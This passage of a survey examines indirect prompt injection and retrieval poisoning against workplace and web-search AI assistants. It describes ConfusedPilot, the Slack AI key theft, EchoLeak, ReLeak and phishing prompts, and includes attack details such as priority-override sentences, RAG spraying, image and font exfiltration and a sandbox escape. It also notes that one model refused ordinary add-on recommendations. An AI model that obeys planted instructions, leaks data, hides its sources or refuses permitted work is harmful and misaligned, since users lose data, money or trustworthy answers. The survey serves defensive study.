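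A narrow request may also look like part of the user's task. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked Claude and Codex to answer an algebra quiz with five visible questions and some invisible text. Neither assistant supplied the cryptographic signature or the details about itself that the hidden text requested, but both solved a hidden sixth problem. Both also mentioned that this problem wasn't on the printed page. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, which is very little evidence, but the result fits the finding by Hofer and colleagues that attacks on GPT-5 worked best when they presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's task.

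An attacker with a narrow goal may have to wait. Planted text about travel claims has no effect until someone asks about travel claims, which may take months if the company's staff rarely travel.

### What an average hides

Suppose a company's assistant answers 100,000 questions and gets 90,000 right, an accuracy of 90%. An attacker's text then spoils ten answers that would have been correct. Accuracy falls to 89.99%. With $N$ questions, of which the attacker affects $|T|$, the fall can never be larger than

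$$\frac{|T|}{N} = \frac{10}{100{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ percentage points}$$

If three in ten employees act on a false address, as in the earlier illustration, three people have given away their bank details.

Most testers would check only a sample and see even less of the effect. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 9.6% chance of containing any of the ten. If it contains one, measured accuracy drops by 0.1 points, while chance alone typically moves the result of a sample that size by about 0.95 points in either direction.

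Rerunning all 100,000 questions and comparing the answers one by one would reveal the ten, but only if nothing else changed. Language models often word their answers differently from one run to the next. If 1% of the answers switched between right and wrong by chance, the tester would have about 1,000 changes to look through.

Testing a short list of sensitive questions works better. If the company checks 50 questions about payments, passwords and bank details, and these include the ten the attacker targeted, accuracy on the list falls by up to 20 percentage points. But the company has to guess what an attacker would target, and it has to run the test on the live index, because a copy without the attacker's email would not reveal the attack.

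### How much harm a narrow goal can do

An attack on ten answers out of 100,000 is not necessarily a small problem, but some of these attacks are harmless or nearly so. The hidden prompt in *Publish to Perish* produced a good review, though the paper would have received one anyway. Elliott's hidden text did not affect the court's ruling, and Howard's assistants only did some extra algebra.

The damage from these attacks depends more on what each manipulated response leads to than on how many responses are affected. A coding agent that trusts a forged review once can merge malicious code into a project that many people use. In one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the assistant's only action was to forward an email, which carried the planted instructions into other people's mailboxes. The victim may also be someone who never used the assistant. A shortlist has a fixed number of places,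 so an applicant who cheats successfully displaces one who didn't cheat. In the Brazilian case, a weak defence could have cost the farm up to R$842,500.

Some people plant text to protect themselves. Lin describes teachers who hide an instruction in an assignment to include certain odd words, which give away students who had a chatbot write the essay. The Turin researchers designed several hidden instructions for conference organisers. One made the chatbot refuse to write the review, and another made it replace some letters with Cyrillic look-alikes. This watermark appeared in 94% of ChatGPT's reviews and 88% of Gemini's. A website owner can also try to deter scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, by planting text that asks any AI reading the page to stop.

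These are technically the same attacks, and it is easy to claim self-defence afterwards. One author defended the hidden instructions in a preprint as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin responds by asking who gains. A real trap would make the chatbot do something conspicuous that doesn't help the author, such as review a different paper, but the instructions in the 18 manuscripts all favoured the people who wrote them. Elliott's audit fails the same test, since asking for a harmless code word would have revealed an AI reader just as well as asking it to agree with him. The Brazilian lawyers' explanation also fails, because a superficial defence by the employer would have helped their client whether or not the AI was reliable.

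The test is less decisive for Alibaba Cloud's message to AI agents. The company had a plausible defensive reason to ask what the agent was doing, but it also asked for the user's email address and the agent's operating instructions, much more than it needed to tell a customer from an intruder.

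## Shared documents, workplace chat and email

An outsider or a junior employee can attack a workplace assistant with a single file, chat message or email. Researchers have published demonstrations of a complete attack through each channel, two of them against Microsoft's Copilot. Criminals have also started hiding prompts in phishing emails, mostly with simpler aims.

### A shared report: ConfusedPilot

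*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who works for the target company. This employee can save a document to the shared drive and share it with colleagues, but has no rights over their files and doesn't touch the assistant's software or anyone's prompts. The name refers to the confused deputy problem, because the employee uses Copilot's authority with colleagues to mislead them.

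The researchers use a fictional clothing company as their example. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing that sales of fleece jackets have risen in all three areas of her region, and recommends expanding. Eve, a saleswoman who works for Alice, writes another report, falsely claiming that sales have fallen and recommending that the company close its operation there. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

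Copilot readily retrieved Eve's report because it had almost the same title as Alice's and covered the same subject. But the false report alone was not enough. Copilot gave Bob both accounts, with the author's name and a link for each, so he could see that one of them had to be wrong and who had written each. Zou and colleagues had avoided this problem by planting enough texts to push out the genuine ones. Eve had planted only one, so Alice's report was still in the context.

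Eve then added a sentence saying that her report took priority over all other documents and that nothing else should be cited. Copilot gave Bob only her account, whether the sentence was at the beginning, middle or end of the report. The researchers also list other wordings, such as a claim that the report has the latest information and everything else is out of date, which is close to the approach CorruptRAG later used. The false report supplied the wrong conclusion, and the added sentence excluded the competing document. The same sentence can be added to a false report on any subject, whereas Zou and colleagues had to write new text for each question.

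Copilot still linked to Eve's report, so Bob could have checked who wrote it. Asking Copilot, for privacy reasons, not to cite the report removed the link. When the researchers also marked the false report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer Bob's question, even though nobody had restricted Alice's report. A junior employee could use this to stop a director from getting answers on a chosen subject.

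Copilot's index takes time to reflect changes to files. With 100 genuine documents on a subject and one planted document, the answers changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, they changed after 406 seconds. After the researchers deleted the false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and gave a link that led to an error page. When they kept the file but removed the false figures, Copilot kept repeating them for about 74 seconds.

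RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that the dead link makes it impossible to identify the attacker. But in their example the dead link still has Eve's name on it, and the company may have a log of who created and deleted the file. The opportunity also lasts only 42 seconds. If Bob asked his question once, at a random moment in an eight-hour day, the chance of it falling within that time would be about 0.15%.

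False figures last much longer if Bob copies them into his own document, because Copilot then indexes that document and deleting Eve's report no longer removes the error. The delay in forgetting deleted files can also expose real secrets. If a manager accidentally shares a confidential file with the wrong colleague and deletes it before the colleague opens it, Copilot could still reveal its contents to that colleague. In the tests, Copilot could use the contents of a deleted genuine file for about 164 seconds.

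These experiments show that the attacks can work, but not how often. The researchers measured delays, not success rates, and generated their test documents from HotpotQA, a public question set, instead of using a real company's files. Several of the printed conversations also combine Alice's true revenue figures with Eve's false percentage declines, and the researchers do not explain whether Copilot mixed up the two reports or someone made a copying mistake.

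### A channel with one member: Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* that one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to steal a secret from another member's private channel.

The victim had saved an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a service, in a private channel that the attacker could not access and that had no other members. The attacker created a public channel, invited nobody and posted one message there. Slack lets every member of a workspace search all its public channels, including those they have never joined, and Slack AI retrieved messages from these channels too. The attacker could therefore add text that Slack AI might use to answer any colleague's question, and the colleague was unlikely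 to notice the channel.

The attacker's message named the key's service so that Slack AI would select it. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the software placed both the private message and the attacker's message in the context. PromptArmor argues that an attacker wouldn't need to know which secrets people had stored, because the search also returned other messages about API keys. That is plausible, but the attacker's message in the published example did name the right service.

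Slack AI followed the message's instructions and showed an error and a link for logging in again, with the victim's key in the link's address. The key would not leave Slack until the victim clicked the link. Their browser would then request the address from the attacker's web server, whose log would record the key. Hovering over the link revealed the full address, so a careful user could have noticed the key there. But the link appeared in the company's own tool, in an answer to a question the user had just asked.

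Slack AI's citations are supposed to list every message that contributed to an answer, but this answer cited only the victim's own private channel. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results. In another demonstration, a planted message made Slack AI respond with a phishing link when a user asked about a particular colleague's messages. That answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, so users could not rely on them to find planted text.

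PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search and view messages in public channels was "intended behavior". This explained why the victim could read the attacker's message, but not how a key from a private channel had ended up in a link to an outside website. Slack patched the flaw after PromptArmor published its findings.

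By the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had begun to use uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. PromptArmor warned that an outsider might now be able to attack without joining the workspace, for example if an employee downloaded a PDF containing hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack. PromptArmor had not tested this attack because it finished testing before the change.

### One email from outside: EchoLeak

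The attackers in ConfusedPilot and the Slack AI case needed an account inside the company, but an attacker using EchoLeak needed only an employee's email address. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot after about three months of reverse-engineering the product, according to Fortune (2025). Ravia (2025) gives the team's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

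An outsider cannot query a company's Copilot, but can email an employee, and Copilot searches that employee's mailbox when the employee asks it something. The researchers' email contained instructions to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address that the attacker controlled, so the attacker did not need to know what that information was.

"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email, and an email about a single subject would match few questions.

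The researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a different workplace subject, such as induction for new staff or leaves of absence, and each repeated the instructions. When the software split the email into pieces, each piece could match a different kind of question and still contain everything the attacker needed. Ravia calls this technique RAG spraying.

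A simple sum shows why it helps. Let $s_j$ be the share of the employee's questions that concern subject $j$, and $r_j$ the probability that the email's section on that subject reaches the context for such a question. Ignoring questions on other subjects, an email covering $m$ subjects has

$$P(\text{selection}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\,r_j$$

Suppose each subject accounts for 3% of an employee's questions, and the email's section on a subject is retrieved for 60% of the questions about it. An email on one subject then enters the context for 1.8% of questions, and an email on ten subjects for 18%. Over 20 independent questions, the chance that the email is retrieved at least once is about 30% with one subject and 98% with ten. The 3% and 60% are made up. Ravia reports that the sprayed email was retrieved for questions on various topics but does not give a rate.

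The team had also considered a more technical method. Changing some characters in a text can greatly alter its vector while leaving it readable to the model that writes the answer, so an attacker could send many altered copies that each match different questions. Tests with an OpenAI embedding model confirmed that such changes could reduce the similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they chose the headings, which anyone could write.

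Once Copilot had retrieved the email, four safeguards might still have stopped or exposed the attack.

- **The injection classifier.** Microsoft used a classifier to detect text containing instructions for the assistant. The researchers worded theirs as requests to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ordinary business emails also ask their recipients to do things, so the classifier had little to go on.
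- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The researchers used another. The employee would still have had to click, as in the Slack attack.
- **The image rule.** Browsers load images automatically, so the researchers replaced the link with an image whose address contained the private data. Microsoft allowed the Copilot page to load images only from approved domains, most of them its own. However, a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.
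- **The citations.** Copilot normally shows which sources it used. The email asked its recipient not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers found the Teams service while looking for a way to remove that step.

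*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the email as making Copilot retrieve internal files and send them out. Ravia describes a more limited attack that could leak only what was in the context, including the chat history, documents Copilot had fetched for the question, and preloaded details such as the user's name. If an employee asked about annual leave, the attack might therefore have leaked little of value, unless an earlier question in the same conversation had brought in something sensitive.

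According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws. It told the researchers that no customers had been affected.

| | ConfusedPilot | Slack AI | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
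| Write access | Employee who can share a file | Member of the Slack workspace | Anyone who can email an employee |
| Selection | False report on the same subject as the real one | Message naming the same service as the victim's key | Long email with sections on many subjects |
| Influence | False evidence, plus an instruction to ignore other documents | Instruction to build a link | Instructions worded for the human recipient |
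| Goal | One false conclusion about sales | Theft of a private key | Theft of the most sensitive data in the context |
| Action needed from the victim | Ask a question and believe the answer | Ask a question and click the link | Ask a question |
| Citation of the planted text | Present until the attacker asked for its removal | Missing in the key theft, present in the phishing test | Missing, at the attacker's request |
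| Status | Researchers' demonstration | Researchers' demonstration, since patched | Researchers' demonstration, since patched |

The attacks that steal data also need a way to get the data out. ConfusedPilot's false report only had to reach Bob in an answer, so the link filter and the image rule would not have affected it.

### ReLeak and other successors

The team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the lab reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot.

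Much as before, an outsider emails an employee, and Copilot later reads the message while handling a normal request. Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop the attack. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". Hofer and colleagues had found similar behavior in GPT-5.

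The three attacks differed in how the data left the company:

- **An image fetched by Bing.** Copilot put private data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine fetched the image from the attacker's server. This closely resembles EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams.
- **A generated file.** Copilot created a document containing a web address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software then visited the address while processing the file. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave after the chat had ended.
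- **Copilot's code interpreter.** Copilot can write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from outside networks. The researchers found a way around the restriction, and a program sent the data straight to their server.

Cato said the attacks could be combined but did not demonstrate all three running together. It reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, so the last flaw stayed open for about three months after Cato reported it. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. The attacks were a security company's tests, although TechRadar described them in its headline as a campaign by hackers.

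The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Their company sells AI security and has an interest in saying so, but the comparison supports part of the criticism. Microsoft can close an exit completely, for example by stopping a service from fetching outside addresses. It has no equivalent fix for the classifier, because the classifier has to distinguish malicious requests from the many legitimate ones in business email. Meanwhile, Copilot gained new abilities, and two of the three exits relied on it creating files and running code.

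Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another data theft attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-24299). Microsoft's rules on loading images varied between versions of Copilot, but its rules on loading fonts were looser. A browser also sends a web request when it loads a font, and that request can carry data out. The researcher found this route by using Copilot itself as the attacker.

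TechTarget's *News brief* reported in January 2026 that instructions in a calendar event's description could make Google's Gemini reveal details of private meetings or create deceptive events. ChatGPT had a related weakness, ZombieAgent, in its connections to other apps. The attacker supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses one at a time. The attack could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

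Two attacks by the security company Varonis used a link in place of a planted email. In Reprompt, reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prewritten request. Copilot treated this as the user's own request, as assistants do with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, so the text did not have to rank in the top K. The request then told Copilot to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the link what the attacker would ask for.

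Reprompt got past Copilot's protection against leaks, which applied only to the first attempt at an action, by having Copilot do everything twice. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but the later SearchLeak attack did. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that one click could expose emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. Microsoft has fixed both flaws, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) treats SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reports of real use.

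### Planted prompts in real phishing mail

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section, but criminals have used planted prompts too. The clearest published example is a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the findings.

The message looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, which makes a file difficult for security software to inspect, and the password was in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or the theft of login details.

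That part was ordinary phishing, but the email also contained a hidden prompt for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent and direct them back to it.

This attack is simpler than EchoLeak at nearly every stage. An assistant asked to summarise new mail reads all of it, so the planted text doesn't need to outrank other messages in a search. The attacker also doesn't need a covert way to send data out, because the summary goes to the employee and the attack relies on the employee to act on it. EchoLeak did not rely on human error, but specialists took months to build it, whereas a phishing gang can add a hidden paragraph to an email it was going to send anyway.

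Barracuda gave other examples, including an invoice email with hidden text. The text is meant to make the assistant's summary include a false priority that tells the employee to change a supplier's payment details. This is similar to the expenses example, except that the attacker wants the company's money to go to the wrong account.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the published findings don't show that any assistant repeated the hidden prompt or that anyone lost money because of it. They are good evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but not that it works. Barracuda also has a commercial interest, since its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already advertised its email protection as a defence against prompt injection.

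Other phishers target the AI filters that decide whether an email reaches the inbox. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that the email security company Sublime Security found phishing emails containing large amounts of harmless text in type too small for people to see. One contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. The hidden text contained no instructions. The senders apparently hoped that so much innocent material would lead a filter to classify the whole email as harmless.

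Luke Wescott, who works on detection at Sublime, had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work." Sublime could only examine emails it had caught, though, so its researchers might have missed successful attempts. The tactic resembles hiding keywords in résumés.

A survey reported by the email security company IRONSCALES in October 2026 suggests that such attacks succeed much more often. Of 501 US technology and security staff at organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, 77% said an AI agent or tool had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% reported a confirmed case. Among organisations with an incident, 42% said an AI tool had summarised or acted on a malicious email or message.

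These figures come from questionnaire answers, without documented cases to support them, and the categories are very broad. An assistant that accurately summarises a phishing email, and even warns the user about it, still counts as having "summarised a malicious email". One that follows an outdated page on the company's own site counts as having acted on misleading content, although nobody attacked it.

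## Web search and browsing

An attacker can publish a web page without an account at the victim's company or an employee's email address. But they can't choose who reads it. The page competes with the rest of the public web, and an assistant sees it only if a search engine, a link or a user leads the assistant there.

When a question needs the web, the assistant writes one or more search queries. The search service returns a ranked list of results, often ten, each with an address, a title, a short summary (the snippet) and sometimes the page's text. The model answers from these, searches again or opens a page. An attacker who controls a page writes its title and can often supply the snippet through a description in the page's code, so planted text can reach a model that never opens the page.

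The page that software reads can also differ from the page a person sees. A browser doesn't display comments in the code, descriptions meant for search engines, or headers, which are lines of technical information that arrive before the page itself. Styling can hide other text, for example by shrinking it to one pixel. A server can recognise an AI agent and send it a different page, a practice known as cloaking.

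### Counting planted prompts

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how often websites contain instructions aimed at AI systems. They used a program to search about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted prompts. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones as a group.

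They confirmed 12,075 planted prompts on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. These extra searches were only for pages with the suspicious phrases, so they don't measure how common such pages are.

Most authors copied or reused wording. Of 363 templates, 54 accounted for 95% of the prompts, and the most common one, which told the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

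Site operators planted 80.6% of the prompts in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

About 70% of the prompts were in parts of the response that browsers never display, and headers alone held half. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of these prompts. Styling hid 2,703, and most of the rest were no longer there. Among the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted prompt.

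The researchers sorted the prompts by objective. A prompt can have more than one, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Objective | Prompts | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protect content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse personal details or copyrighted work |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a set phrase in a form or job application |
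| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who wants scrapers to collect useless data may consider it self-defence. Fewer than one prompt in a thousand was designed to steal data.

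To test these prompts, the researchers took 100 distinct ones, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. Models followed the planted prompt in 3.9% of trials when software had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1% with the page's code intact, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the raw response, including headers. Small models had the highest rate, at 8.0% on plain text. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the planted prompt in 5 of their 800 trials.

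The researchers attribute this to plain text removing the clues that a passage was hidden, so the model takes it for ordinary content. The low rates for code and raw responses are less reassuring than they look, since 20.3% and 25.8% of those trials failed, mostly because of inputs too long for the model. The snapshots allow a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of their trials failed, and compliance was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

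In six trials the model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The rates for the three formats other than the raw response are too low if any site in the sample placed a prompt in a header, because those formats omit headers.

### Scans, hunts and sandbox tests

In April 2026 Google reported a similar scan of several Common Crawl snapshots, each of 2–3 billion pages. Software searched for known phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the user's files, but judged most of them to be experiments or pranks.

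Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for snapshot size, which can vary enough to produce such a rise by itself.

The same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint had found in its monitoring data. One gave complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another told the AI to delete what looks like a backup folder. Others were much milder. One hidden notice, which Forcepoint classed as a denial-of-service attack, asked for a poem about corn as a fallback.

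Sewani takes templates shared across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse but no evidence of coordination, and reuse can also come from people copying prompts they have seen. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Some operators clearly intend fraud. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling any AI reviewer that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 called this the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an advertisement checker in use. It rates attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders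 can rarely see which ones succeed.

The clearest example of an attacker working on both selection and influence is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler. One site posed as documentation for a Python library that doesn't exist. Its operators filled the page with keywords about installing the library and fixing errors, to put it at the top of search results. In hidden text, they told AI agents that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error, and gave a payment link. People who opened the site in a browser saw the same payment options, so the operators were also targeting human developers.

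An invented library name has almost no competition in a search engine, but an agent needs a reason to search for it. A project that mentions the library could supply one. Zscaler found ten repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that linked to similar fake sites.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the current flagship models.

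The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text instructed models to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank login". None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler included the real site in the context. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the context included other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the context contained only the fake page.

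Zscaler did not show that these campaigns caused financial losses, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that they did. Zscaler's test payments used no real money. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake library's site had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

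None of these investigations had data from victims, such as the logs of an agent that obeyed a planted prompt outside a test. The archive scans are the best evidence of how common known wordings are, but they miss unfamiliar wordings, false evidence, pages behind a login and pages that show planted text only to AI agents. Monitoring data can reveal live fraud, but not how much of the web is fraudulent. Zscaler's sandbox shows that some models would pay once they reach the page, but not how often an agent doing ordinary work would reach it.

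### Becoming the page an assistant cites

Ranking first can be easy if few pages answer the question. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself as a champion. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick takes about 20 minutes and that the topic is easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it. Germain needed only write access to his own site, and no page contradicted him.

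Questions such as which cat food to buy have thousands of competing answers. Companies now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), a service that aims to make AI systems mention a client more often or more favourably. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed one such service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend an invented product as the best in its category.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network that does this commercially. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a made-up company, then searched three Chinese publishing platforms for other clients of the accounts that had posted them. They identified 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparently paid articles. On Bilibili, one of the platforms, the median account had nine followers, so the articles depend on search engines and assistants to find them. Among the network's main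 Bilibili accounts, the share of articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the shopping questions that the articles answered. Of the 1,580 distinct pages the assistants cited, 4.5% came from accounts known to belong to the network. The share rises to 20% if every page that names the client is counted, but some of those pages are independent coverage.

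The choice of platform strongly affected whether assistants cited an account. Among accounts that had promoted the clients in this test, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, which the search company Baidu owns, but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Known network accounts had written 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, and none of those cited by ChatGPT. An attacker can therefore improve their chance of selection by publishing on platforms that a particular search engine favors.

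Tang and colleagues also measured how often answers named the clients, comparing 14 clients that had long-running campaigns with a leading brand in each client's category. Answers named the clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant once they grouped the answers by question.

The researchers conclude that paid placement works, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They didn't compare answers from before and after a client bought articles, and some clients also have genuine coverage. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, either in this test or in another with 40 clients. The category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food and air conditioners.

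In one campaign, the network's wording did reach the answers. The network's accounts had published 1,185 articles naming a client's bicycle brand, and many of them described the market as one king and four queens, with that brand as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it gave that hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

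### What changes the recommendation

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether an attacker's pages influence the final answer, assuming the attacker could get them ranked. They did not assume that the attacker controlled any well-known website. They wrote 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, collected real Google results for each, and replaced either the first result or the first three with pages promoting a product or service of the attacker's choice. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended that product or service.

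Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini at 0.8%, and depended as much on the type of attack as on the model.

| What the attacker's results contained | Average for 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statement | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet, neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
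| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Instructions, which the archive scans count, had almost no effect. The most successful attacks used false evidence from several apparent sources, which the model treated as confirmation. These attacks contained no instructions or hidden content.

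In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one false source, 55% with two agreeing sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. This favours attackers who can publish under many names, like the network that Tang and colleagues traced.

The attacker still has to get the pages into the search results. Suppose each page has a 30% chance of appearing, independently of the others. A single page would then change the recommendation about 12% of the time, and three pages that seem to come from different sources would change it about 30% of the time.

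Instructing the models to check and compare sources helped, but not enough. It lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

A model that resists in one setting may fail in another. The researchers planted three sources praising a nonexistent add-on for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, then asked GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons. It recommended the fake in all ten tests and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten tests without an attack. In eight of those, it rejected OpenClaw itself or a genuine way of extending it.

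Honest rewriting seems to achieve much less. *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested methods for making a page's content more convincing to a model without deception. It reports that most of them were largely ineffective, and that moving the source higher in the model's context worked better. In the tests on Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, placing three agreeing fakes at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference. The two experiments measured different things. A genuine page competes with other pages for a better place in the answer, whereas three fakes that all name the same unfamiliar brand may stand out wherever they are.

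Text tuned to influence the model can have a large effect once it is among the candidates. *SCI-Defense* (2026) reports 1,152 attacks in which a seller's own text argued for its product, which reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the attack. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 methods of manipulating rankings and concluded that the effective ones are detectable but hard to filter out.

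Search engines have spent decades fighting spam, and that work still gives some protection. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which the search stage removed traditional spam, but text aimed at the answering model still worked. The promotional articles in the Chinese network may get through because each one reads like an ordinary buying guide. Tang and colleagues argue that platforms should look at how accounts behave together, since the text of a single article provides little evidence of manipulation.

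### Open publishing and workplace access

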